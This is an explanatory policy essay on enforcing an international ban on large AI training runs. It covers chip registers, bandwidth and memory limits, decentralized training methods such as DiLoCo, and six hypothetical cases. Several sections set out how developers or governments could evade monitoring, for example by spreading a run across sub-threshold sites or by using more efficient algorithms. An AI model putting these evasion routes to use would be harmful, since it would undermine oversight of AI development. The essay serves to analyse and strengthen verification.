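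The government then raised the limit because it wanted chips to be sold to China. Since January 2026, officials have been able to approve these sales case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, qualifies without a loophole. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips.

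Under a ban, the monitor could remove much of the incentive to design chips like the A800 by adding up TPP across a whole cluster. Each chip would then count in proportion to its processing power. It would take 107 H20s to match the TPP of 16 H100s, so a buyer limited by total TPP would get no more processing power by choosing the weaker chip. The H20 would still be more useful than its TPP indicates, because it has fast memory.

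### Gaming chips and older chips

A monitor who adds up chips also has to decide how to treat those that people buy for other purposes. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card that originally cost about $1,600, has a TPP of about 5,285. That put it above the 2023 limit, and NVIDIA released a slightly slower version for China. On paper, 16 H100s equal 48 of the original cards or 51 A100s, a chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2020.

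Gaming cards are worse for large training runs than their TPP suggests, because they have less memory and slower connections. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis. Scher and Thiergart warn that if people learned to combine many gaming cards in one training run, verification would face major problems and monitoring could intrude on ordinary owners' privacy. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice any large collection of the cards.

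The draft treaty's definition of AI chips can include hardware designed for other purposes, but governments only have to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, and don't have to register every card. This seems right as long as a dangerous model requires thousands of gaming cards, but it would leave a large gap if a few dozen were enough.

### Having chips and breaking the rules

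Even a perfect chip register shows only who could break a ban. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about three and a half minutes if they could all work on one job. The company uses them for search, advertising, cloud customers and training, and a chip count doesn't show how they are divided among these uses.

A trigger based on the number of chips a company owns can also flag the wrong company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so the trigger would flag their suppliers and miss two of the leading developers. The monitor would have to know who uses each chip, which Epoch AI's ownership data don't cover.

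The newest American rule counts by user. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19 and applies to foreign data centers that rent computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. A license is required once those customers together have access to a total TPP of more than 12 million, or about 758 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers linked to work as a unit count as one, and the rule also applies if an operator takes on such customers after buying the chips.

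This is closer to what a ban needs, but 758 H100s at 40% utilization could still reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 39 days. The rule also depends on operators knowing who ultimately owns their customers, and it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks. Someone therefore has to judge what the chips are for, and officials review license applications individually.

A missing chip is better suited to an automatic trigger. If a chip is registered to a building and inspectors can't find it there, something is wrong, whatever the chip was being used for. Most alarms would still have innocent causes. Chips can take weeks or months to get from the manufacturer to a working cluster, and clerical errors affecting one chip in 10,000 would leave about 2,000 of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, enough for 125 clusters of 16.

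Inspectors can't switch off a chip they can't find unless it was built to be shut down remotely. The automatic response to missing chips could instead be to stop deliveries of new chips to their owner until the missing ones are found. A false alarm would then do little damage, and honest owners would have a strong reason to keep accurate records.

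## Do connection speed and memory make good triggers?

The connections between chips help a monitor judge whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, because ordinary training moves far more data between chips than inference does. A monitor couldn't determine this from a register listing 1,000 chips. Memory is also relevant, because chips can't train a model that doesn't fit in it. A monitor could limit connection speed or memory without reading anyone's code.

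### Why training needs faster links

Developers usually spread a training run over many chips by giving each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the text. After every step, each group sends out a gradient, a list with one proposed change for every parameter, and gets back the average of all the lists, so that every copy is updated in the same way. For inference, a group that already holds the model only has to receive questions and send out answers.

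Scher and Thiergart estimate the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Most of its pre-training used groups of 128 H100s, and each step took about 6.2 seconds. At 2 bytes per parameter, each group has to send

$$\frac{405 \times 10^{9} \times 2\ \text{bytes}}{6.2\ \text{s}} \approx 131\ \text{GB/s}$$

and receive the same amount. For inference, Meta reported that 16 chips could read about 5,000 tokens a second, so 128 chips should manage about 40,000. The model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one:

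$$40{,}000 \times \frac{17}{8}\ \text{bytes} \approx 85\ \text{KB/s}$$

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. The inference figure could be somewhat too low, since larger groups may handle more tokens per chip than the 16-chip test suggests. It could also be too high, since models generate tokens more slowly than they process input, and tokens compress well. Even if inference needed ten times the estimated bandwidth, training would still need about 150,000 times as much as inference.

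### A speed limit inside a known data center

Scher and Thiergart suggest putting a limit in that gap. Chips within a group of 128 would keep their fast connections, so they could still run a large model together, but very little data could pass in or out of the group.

Scher and Thiergart want the limit to slow even low-communication training, which needs much less bandwidth than ordinary training. They assume that developers can make each exchange 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, so that each group sends about 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. To make this training take about 100 times longer than it otherwise would, they propose a limit of 125 KB/s in each direction, which is 1 megabit per second (Mb/s). Text inference needs 85 KB/s, which is just within the limit.

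Inspectors could use visits and cameras to check the networking equipment. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could have the equipment ready in under two years. They also suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, in case someone has hidden a transmitter inside.

Copying Llama 3.1 405B onto the chips at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. The monitor would have to control what passes through then. Models that produce images or video might also need more than 1 Mb/s, so Scher and Thiergart would put these models in separate groups under closer supervision.

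Developers can also split a model by layers, so that each group of chips passes its intermediate results to the next. This needs less bandwidth than exchanging gradients. But Scher and Thiergart calculate that under their limit, such a run would process only about 1,250 tokens a second, even allowing for a hundredfold gain from compression and similar improvements, compared with about 2.6 million for Meta's run.

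Training that consists mostly of inference is harder to stop. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect's reinforcement learning run on a 32-billion-parameter model. The chips that generated text for the run used four times as much compute as the chips that trained on it. A bandwidth limit, like power sensors, would not separate this text generation from ordinary inference. The limit would still slow down reinforcement learning, because the generating chips need updated parameters every few steps, and sending 32 billion parameters at 1 Mb/s takes about six days. It would do almost nothing to stop a model whose parameters stay fixed from generating synthetic data.

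Within a known data center, this limit would make a good automatic trigger. It is clear whether a connection exceeds 1 Mb/s outside the permitted times, and the monitor can respond by cutting the connection, which is easy to reverse. The limit doesn't cover buildings that inspectors don't know about, and a government that left the treaty could quickly replace the slow equipment.

### Bandwidth in the definition of a cluster

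The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead uses bandwidth to decide which chips count as one cluster. Under its definition, quoted in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers is more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or if somebody has networked them to work on a job together. Without such a rule, an owner could divide a large cluster on paper into parts that are each below the 16-chip line.

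The drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the connections between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center. Ordinary people therefore wouldn't break the rule by accident.

But low-communication training also fits under the limit. In Scher and Thiergart's example, ordinary training needs about 1,050 Gbit/s per group, while low-communication training needs only about 0.1 Gbit/s, 240 times less than the limit in the definition. A limit low enough to catch low-communication training would also catch many ordinary internet connections.

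The definition's last condition covers low-communication training, since it includes chips that work together at any speed. But to apply it, a monitor has to know what the chips are doing. MIRI acknowledges that the draft already forbade this kind of training and that the difficulty is enforcing the rule.

### How low-communication training works

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), in 2023. It works in rounds:

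1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, $H$, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved and shares the difference.
4. The differences are averaged and applied to the shared model as one large update, and the next round begins.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a later paper from Google, writes the average over $M$ sites as

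$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left(\theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_m\right)$$

where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ stands for the parameters at the start of the round and $\theta_m$ for those that site $m$ ends up with. The update also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, which makes the model much better than simple averaging would.

Exchanging data only once every $H$ steps cuts the total amount exchanged by a factor of $H$. The original experiments gave good results with $H = 500$, though on a model with only 150 million parameters.

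The saving makes training less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and their average is not quite what a single cluster would have learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this drift as the method's central limitation. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run in one cluster.

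Researchers have since reduced the required bandwidth further. Sites can send only the largest changes, use fewer bits for each, and carry the rest over to the next round. In Streaming DiLoCo, the sites keep training while they exchange different parts of the model at different times, so they need less bandwidth at any one moment.

Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, also removes the need for every site to run at the same speed. A coordinator updates the model once enough sites have sent their results, and slow or broken sites catch up later. The paper simulates 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year. With the chips split into eight independent groups, the system did useful work 88% of the time. The figure was 58% for a single group that could continue without its broken chips, and 27% for one that couldn't. The real experiments used only thousands of chips.

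According to NeuronFeed, Google DeepMind's bandwidth figures for eight data centers are 0.84 Gbit/s with the new method and 198 Gbit/s with the conventional one. The 25 Gbit/s limit falls between them, so by bandwidth alone the conventional setup would count as one cluster and the new one as eight.

Companies have ordinary reasons to develop these methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents the latest version as a way to train across distant data centers and cope with hardware failures. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that companies could build smaller data centers wherever the grid has spare power and train one frontier model across all of them. Data centers with fast enough connections between them don't need DiLoCo. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart and kept over 96% of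 the speed it had reached in one. These sites are big and conspicuous, so a monitor can find them and add up their chips. Training over the public internet is a more serious challenge for a ban.

### The largest runs so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model of the same name, the largest trained this way over the internet. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants contributed in total, with at most 20 in any round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with a seventh as many parameters, the figure was about 82%.

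The newest run, Pluralis-8B, is smaller. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributors trained the model over 40 days, mostly on consumer chips. The run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralized cluster of H100s. The table gives training compute by the $6 \cdot P \cdot D$ formula.

| Model | Reported | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Share of $10^{24}$ FLOP |
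|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | 6% |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | 48% |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | 3% |

The company 0G also advertises a training framework that it has demonstrated with 107 billion parameters. It presents this as a framework rather than as a model anyone can download, like Covenant-72B.

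Covenant-72B is far from the frontier. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, scored 65.6% with nearly twice as much training text. Meta's model did better on several other tests. Still, the comparison shows that training over slow connections doesn't have to ruin a model of this size.

Covenant-72B also gives a way to check Scher and Thiergart's allowance for better methods. Participants sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for the size of each and 12 bits for its position. Compared with sending all of them as 32-bit numbers, that is a saving of

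$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 32}{64 \times (2 + 12)} \approx 146$$

or about 73 compared with the 16-bit numbers that Scher and Thiergart assumed. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps, so the total saving was about 2,200-fold. Scher and Thiergart had allowed for 10,000-fold. If developers could combine the same compression with DiLoCo's 500 steps, the saving would be about 36,500-fold, but a limit of 1 Mb/s would still make training on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B about 29 times slower. The proposed limit for known data centers therefore holds up fairly well so far.

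### How far can internet training grow?

Epoch AI thinks bandwidth probably won't stop developers from training much larger models over the internet, but doubts that they will reach the frontier this decade. The main obstacle is getting enough chips. When Epoch AI wrote, the largest active decentralized network ran at about $9 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, roughly 300 times slower than a frontier data center. The largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Even if both trends continued, decentralized training would need about five and a half years to catch up.

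To see whether such growth could last, Epoch AI looked at other projects that pool people's hardware. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at $2.43 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s, enough for about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money could build an AI data center capable of a $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP training run. But the companies that can afford frontier training have little reason to do it over the internet, since their own data centers are more efficient.

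This is reassuring for a law that targets the world's largest models, but much less so for a ban with a low threshold. A project the size of Folding@home could use about 20 times $10^{24}$ FLOP, and training Covenant-72B already took almost half of $10^{24}$ FLOP.

A ban would make this kind of growth harder, though. The Covenant-72B project recruited participants openly and coordinated them on a public blockchain, which no secret project could do. Each participant also needed at least eight B200 chips, enough computing power to exceed the draft treaty's 16-chip line, so every site would have had to register under the treaty, however slow its internet connection.

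### Why MIRI added a memory limit

A training run spread across many sites, each too small to require registration, is more worrying. Rahman modelled such runs and found that they could exceed every current and proposed training threshold using hardware below every registration threshold, though the cost rises steeply with scale.

In April 2026, MIRI responded by adding memory to the definition of a cluster. Owners would have to register any set of chips that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing speed or accelerator memory (1,280 GB). Some chips have much more memory for their speed than an H100 does, so under the old definition, which counted only speed, a site could stay below the limit and still hold a much larger model than 16 H100s could.

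During training, the chips have to store more than the parameters. They also need space for the gradients and for the optimizer's running records, which together with the parameters typically take about 16 bytes per parameter. A site at the memory limit therefore has room for a model of about

$$\frac{1{,}280 \times 10^{9}}{16} = 80\ \text{billion parameters}$$

With the usual 20 tokens per parameter, training that model takes about $7.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, just under the strict threshold of $10^{24}$. This rough estimate suggests that the two limits are well matched. A developer could go far beyond the threshold by training a model of that size on more text, but the extra compute would help less and less.

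MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. A doubled cost might not deter a government, so the number of sites probably matters more. If each site had an independent 1% chance of being found, 20 sites would have an 82% chance of all escaping detection, but 100 sites would have only a 37% chance. MIRI expects a frontier-scale operation to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and thinks whistleblowers and inspectors would very likely expose it. This argument is weaker for smaller runs closer to the strict threshold.

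The estimates come from a simulation that extends published experiments to much larger runs, so they could be wrong in either direction. Memory limits only what one site can hold. In the Agora system, each participant stored only part of the model, so participants with little memory could still contribute to a larger one. This approach needs more communication between sites, and the Pluralis-8B run lost over a third of its efficiency. If the approach improves, the memory limit will be less effective.

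Memory is very easy to observe. It is built into the chip's package, manufacturers publish the amount, and a register that lists chip types is enough to calculate the total. But it is a poor sign of danger, because chips with a lot of memory are also good for inference. The limit will also catch more harmless sites over time as manufacturers add memory to each chip, and a server with eight B200s already exceeds it. Crossing the memory limit should therefore lead to registration and monitoring, with automatic enforcement only against undeclared sites, as with the limit on connection speed.

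### Will decentralized training defeat compute thresholds?

In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional in late 2024, AI policy writer Dean Ball wrote that a compute threshold might work for a year or two as a way of naming the few largest AI companies. He expected it to fail as the basis for anything lasting, because compute gets cheaper, small models catch up with large ones, and reasoning models gain ability through inference. Decentralized training adds to these problems because a developer can divide $10^{26}$ FLOP among many places. If cloud companies have to identify only those customers who exceed a threshold, customers can avoid being identified by staying below it.

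Ball was unsure whether developers could train across data centers with different owners or different chips, and considered a Folding@home for frontier AI unlikely. But Ball expected progress because almost everyone in the field stood to gain from better methods, including large companies short of electricity, universities with a few hundred chips each, and Chinese developers under export controls. Training runs since then support that prediction.

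Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* collects several replies. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call the fears overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even across several sites, and governments can track their chip purchases. Cloud companies know who rents large amounts of compute, and they could share that information to detect anyone splitting a run among several of them. Linking the sites would also take a lot of new fiber-optic cable, which is hard to lay in secret.

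Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, said that the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training on ordinary computers. Transformer notes that reinforcement learning requires fewer exchanges between chips and may be easier to decentralize, though Erdil considered this highly uncertain.

The replies still look right for frontier models. Nobody has trained one over the internet, and the few companies that could afford to would be easy to watch. The replies are weaker for runs of $10^{24}$ FLOP, because far more than a dozen organizations have enough chips for one. The point about cables is also weaker, because Covenant-72B needed no new cables.

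Ball concludes that governments should assume they don't control AI development and prepare institutions to deal with the results, and thinks heavy-handed control would drive much of the development underground. Decentralized training alone doesn't establish that conclusion. It makes rules about individual sites easier to evade, but a decentralized run needs more chips than a centralized one to produce the same model. If governments could account for nearly all AI chips, a developer would have trouble collecting enough of them, even across many buildings. If a large share of the chips is unaccounted for, limiting each site's bandwidth and memory won't make up for it.

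## Which triggers would fire in the same six cases?

Chip registers, cluster limits and training totals each leave different gaps, as six cases show. The cases use the limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and every chip is an H100.

- The large run: a developer trains a new model with $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP on 10,000 chips in one declared data center. DeepSeek-V3 took about this much.
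- The retrained model: somebody downloads an open model and trains it further with $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP on 16 chips.
- The chatbot data center: a declared site with 10,000 chips only answers users' questions.
- The weather supercomputer: a national weather service runs its forecasts on 1,000 chips at a declared site.
- The scattered run: ten sites with 15 chips each train one model over the internet for a year.
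- The eight-chip run: a small team trains a model with $10^{21}$ FLOP, using an algorithm 1,000 times as efficient as today's.

The table treats each metric as if it were the only trigger, but under the draft treaty, owners of a cluster above the limit only have to declare it and accept monitoring. The draft has no limit on effective compute, so the table assumes a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, with the start of the treaty as the reference date.

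| Case | Training compute | Effective compute | Cluster speed | Missing chips | Bandwidth and memory | Could the monitor know? | Right to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large run | Fires | Fires | Fires | No | Fires | Yes | Yes |
| Retrained model | Fires | Only if the original training counts | No | No | No | Probably not | Usually |
| Chatbot data center | No | No | Fires | No | Fires | Yes | No |
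| Weather supercomputer | No | No | Fires | No | Fires | Yes | No |
| Scattered run | Fires | Fires | Not at any one site | Only if the chips came from a declared site | Not at any one site | Probably not | Yes |
| Eight-chip run | No | Fires | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A trigger based on training compute would be correct in five of the six cases, but in two of those five the monitor probably couldn't find out the total. Cluster speed is much easier to observe, but a trigger based on it would be correct in only one case. Six hand-picked cases prove little by themselves, but one would expect cluster speed to do poorly because it doesn't measure what the chips are doing.

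### Large sites in plain view

At 40% utilization, the large run crosses the monitored threshold after 42 minutes and the strict threshold after nearly three days, and it finishes in about nine days. Inspectors at the site would have to approve the run before it started, so the developer would need to disguise it as permitted work.

The chatbot data center has 625 times as many chips as the draft leaves unmonitored, but it can stay open if inspectors can confirm that the chips aren't training anything. If they can't, the owner has to switch the chips off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. The burden of proof is therefore on the owner, and a harmless site may have to switch off its chips because verification technology is too weak to clear it.

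The weather supercomputer is harder to clear. The draft's examples of clusters that need monitoring include "every supercomputer", whatever it computes. A weather simulation divides the atmosphere among many chips, which exchange results after every time step, so its network traffic and power use can look a lot like those of a training run. The bandwidth limit that would keep a chatbot site from training would also make forecasting impossible on the supercomputer.

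*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several ways to deal with such work. The weather service could move to ordinary processors, or replace the simulation with a neural network that inspectors can check like any other. Inspectors could also classify the work from its code or data traffic. If the code isn't secret, they can read it, which seems the best option for most weather services. Scher and Thiergart suggest recording a chip's power use while an inspector reviews the code, then checking only that later power use matches the recording. That should suit forecasts, which run on a fixed daily schedule.

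The draft would also let the agency restrict the number formats that chips can use. Weather simulations often need 64-bit numbers, and an H100 does at most 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. A chip locked to 64-bit arithmetic could still run weather simulations but would train a language model very slowly.

Neural networks for weather forecasting are easier to accommodate. Google DeepMind trained its 2023 model GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 of Google's own chips. Together, these chips are about as fast as nine H100s, and at 40% utilization they would have done about $8.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, just under the monitored threshold. The agency could exempt larger models of this kind.

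### Runs below the hardware limits

The retrained model exceeds the $10^{23}$ FLOP limit on post-training, but the cluster that trains it is exactly at the cluster limit, not over it. With 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, as the draft assumes for small clusters, the job takes 146 days. If the developer used 1,000 chips in a declared data center instead, the job would take about six days, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing.

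Stopping this run is usually right, because the extra training could add a dangerous ability to a model that anyone can download. But the limit would also stop training with a harmless purpose, such as teaching the model Welsh, unless the developer got an exemption in advance.

The scattered run needs only 150 chips, which cost less than $5 million at mid-2025 prices. Each site has 1,200 GB of accelerator memory, 80 GB below the limit. Each does about $4.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in a year, so the ten together do $4.7 \times 10^{24}$. Training over slow connections reduces this to the equivalent of roughly $3 \times 10^{24}$, as much as the large run.

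The 150 chips are legally one cluster because the draft counts chips that work together at any connection speed. But a monitor at one of the sites would see only a cluster small enough to be legal, with an internet connection. Random searches wouldn't help much either, because inspectors would need to visit about 61,000 of the 235,000 American businesses that Parshall considers possible hosts for such a cluster to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten sites.

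A government could do the same on a much larger scale. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers. If the division added 30% to the cost, they think a government determined to cheat could easily afford it. Each of those sites would be far above the 16-chip limit, so finding one would prove a violation. With ten sites of 15 chips, inspectors would also have to show that the chips were working together.

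### How one metric covers another's gap

The draft combines several of these metrics. It begins with chip factories, where inspectors record new chips and follow them to declared sites. This register helps the monitor check whether an owner has declared every large cluster. Inspectors then use the declared size of a cluster to decide how closely to watch the site. The chatbot data center's 10,000 chips could reach the strict threshold in three days, so they need continuous monitoring. A declared cluster of 20 chips would take more than a year and a half, even on the draft's optimistic assumptions, so a visit every few months might be enough. Inspectors can also use a site's chips and their hours of use to check the training totals that developers declare.

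The list of permitted techniques lets inspectors block efficiency gains that the FLOP total doesn't measure. Suppose two developers each declare a run of $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, but one has found a method that improves efficiency as much as the transformer did. Matching that run with the old methods would take about $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Inspectors who read the code would see that the method isn't on the list and refuse to approve the run.

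Each layer depends on the one before it. Inspectors can't check the techniques in a run they don't know about, and they probably won't know about a run if its cluster is undeclared. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three parts: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, keeping new chips from escaping the system, and finding hidden chips. They find that existing proposals concentrate on monitored chips, although finding hidden ones is the part that fails first as the threshold falls. As a last resort, enforcers can always cut the power to a building that holds monitored chips, but they can't do this for hidden chips until they find the building.

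### Six ways to check the same rule

Baker and colleagues use the word "layer" differently. Each of their six layers is a complete way of checking compliance:

1. security features built into the chips
2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure things like power use
4. whistleblower programs
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence work

The layers in MIRI's design do different jobs, so if one fails, no other layer does its job. Baker and colleagues propose six layers that all do the same job, and the other five would still work if one failed.

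The value of redundancy is easy to calculate if the layers fail independently. If each layer misses 30% of violations, all six miss the same one only

$$0.3^6 \approx 0.07\%$$

of the time. But a violator will choose the place where the fewest layers work. If only whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could expose a hidden site, a violation there would escape $0.3^2 = 9\%$ of the time, more than a hundred times as often. Baker and colleagues make the same point in general terms: a system is about as strong as its weakest part. The failures may also not be independent, since a government that can silence its engineers can probably also coach them for interviews.

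The two designs would fit together well because the draft already lists most of these methods as options for monitoring declared clusters, and Baker and colleagues work out how to build them. Monitoring under the draft has to start with existing methods. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the chip features and sensors until researchers substantially improve them.

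The designs apply to very different amounts of compute, though. Baker and colleagues consider only work that takes thousands of chips several months. Even if that means 2,000 H100s for two months, it comes to about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP at 40% utilization, four times MIRI's strict threshold. A system built to their specification might not cover the large run, at $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Baker and colleagues chose this scope partly to keep governments out of small computing projects, and partly because methods based on sampling and estimates can't reliably tell a small violation from measurement error.

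So the six layers are better evidence that governments could enforce a limit of $10^{26}$ or $10^{27}$ FLOP, where the missing chip-hours would be hard to overlook. It would be a mistake to cite them as evidence that governments could enforce a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP.

### Why the monitored threshold is lower

A monitored threshold at a hundredth of the strict one looks like an early warning, but on a fast cluster the warning is short. If the chips work at a combined speed $S$, the time between the two thresholds is

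$$\frac{10^{24} - 10^{22}}{S}$$

which is about 70 hours for 10,000 H100s and seven hours for 100,000. Lowering the monitored threshold wouldn't help. Even at zero, it would add only 42 minutes for the smaller cluster and four minutes for the larger one.

The duty to report a run before it starts provides the useful warning, because it lets inspectors read the code, check the techniques and compare the planned total with the limit before training begins. The lower threshold also makes it a violation to keep a run secret. If inspectors find an unreported run that has reached $10^{23}$ FLOP, they can stop it without proving that the developer meant to go past $10^{24}$.

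The monitored threshold can't be too low, or people will cross it by accident. Scher and colleagues consider $10^{22}$ FLOP more than a hobbyist would use without noticing.

The draft's procedure for disputes between governments is too slow to stop a run in progress. A country that suspects another of cheating sends a notice, and the other has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation isn't convincing, the next step is an inspection, and inspectors get access within 24 hours of the decision to hold one. In those six days, 10,000 H100s could do about $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, twice the forbidden total. Inspectors at declared sites therefore need the power to pause a run themselves, and the draft lets the agency order a pause.

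The agency's executive council has to approve inspections of undeclared sites by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, although a refusal would look suspicious and the other country would still have its intelligence services.

### How far apart should alarm and action be?

Measurement error calls for a second gap, between the reading that sets off an alarm and the reading that justifies a penalty. Suppose the monitor's estimate can be wrong by a factor of $k$ in either direction. To be sure of stopping a run before it reaches the limit $L$, the monitor has to raise the alarm when its estimate reaches

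$$\frac{L - S \cdot t}{k}$$

where $t$ is the time it takes to respond. To be sure that the developer really broke the limit, it has to wait for an estimate of $k \cdot L$.

With the 30% error that the European Commission accepts, $k$ is 1.3. If inspectors need a day to respond to an alarm about 10,000 H100s, the chips can do another $3.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP before they act. For a limit of $10^{24}$, the alarm should then go off at about $5 \times 10^{23}$, and penalties should begin at $1.3 \times 10^{24}$. With 100,000 H100s, the chips reach the limit in seven hours, which is too fast for inspectors to respond to any alarm during the run, so either the response has to be automatic or the run has to be approved before it starts.

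Worse measurements widen the gap. A monitor that knows the chips and the hours, but not whether utilization is 30% or 50% or whether the numbers are 8-bit or 16-bit, can only narrow the total to a more than threefold range. Taking the middle of that range gives a $k$ of about 1.8. Even with an instant response, the alarm would have to go off at $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and penalties would have to wait until $1.8 \times 10^{24}$. A developer who knew this could aim for a total just below the penalty line. The limit should therefore be at least a factor of $k$ below the level that people fear.

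Between the two readings, the monitor should take steps it can reverse. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation, then investigating the site more closely, then demanding more intrusive checks, and in extreme cases having the chips switched off while the investigation continues. They also suggest partial penalties, because otherwise a country could commit a serious violation through many ambiguous ones. An automatic trigger should pause the chips first, because the run could finish during a day of questions. Pausing the weather supercomputer during a hurricane would be unacceptable, so the monitor should have a list, made in advance, of sites it must not pause without asking a person.

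Small violations can also add up. A developer might do half of a forbidden run in the unexplained hours of a declared data center and half at a hidden site. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the amount that each check is allowed to miss. For a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, inspectors at declared sites could leave no more than about 350,000 H100-hours unexplained, and the search for hidden sites would have to rule out enough computing capacity to do the other half.

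These corrections are all small compared with the hundredfold gap between the draft's two thresholds. Measurement error alone would justify a gap of perhaps two to four times. Other risks, especially better algorithms, have to justify the rest.

### The run that no layer catches

The eight-chip run is below every limit in the draft that a monitor could check. It uses a tenth of the monitored threshold, half the permitted cluster speed and half the permitted memory. The owner doesn't have to declare the chips or ask for approval, and the list of permitted techniques doesn't apply to such a small run. Under the draft's assumptions about speed, training takes about 35 hours.

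Effective compute is the only metric that would fire, at $10^{24}$ FLOP. But the monitor would need to test the model to calculate it, and has no reason to suspect that the model exists. From outside, the run looks like thousands of harmless ones. With ordinary methods, $10^{21}$ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 3 billion parameters on 58 billion tokens, which a university group might do for a paper.

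A thousandfold improvement is a lot to assume, since it would take three or four innovations as valuable as the transformer, or roughly four to six years of progress at recent rates. The draft forbids the research that would lead to it, however small or large the project. Scher and colleagues think a large secret effort would probably be noticed, but concede that a smaller one "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware". A small team also has fewer potential whistleblowers.

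Lowering the limits would bring this run under monitoring, along with many university laboratories, but after a further tenfold improvement the next run would fall below the new limits.

Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to prevent violations of this kind indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. Scher and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by saying that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favor the attacker so strongly that no defense would be ready in time. If they are right, the ban depends on nobody finding the algorithm, and no measurement of hardware can guarantee that.
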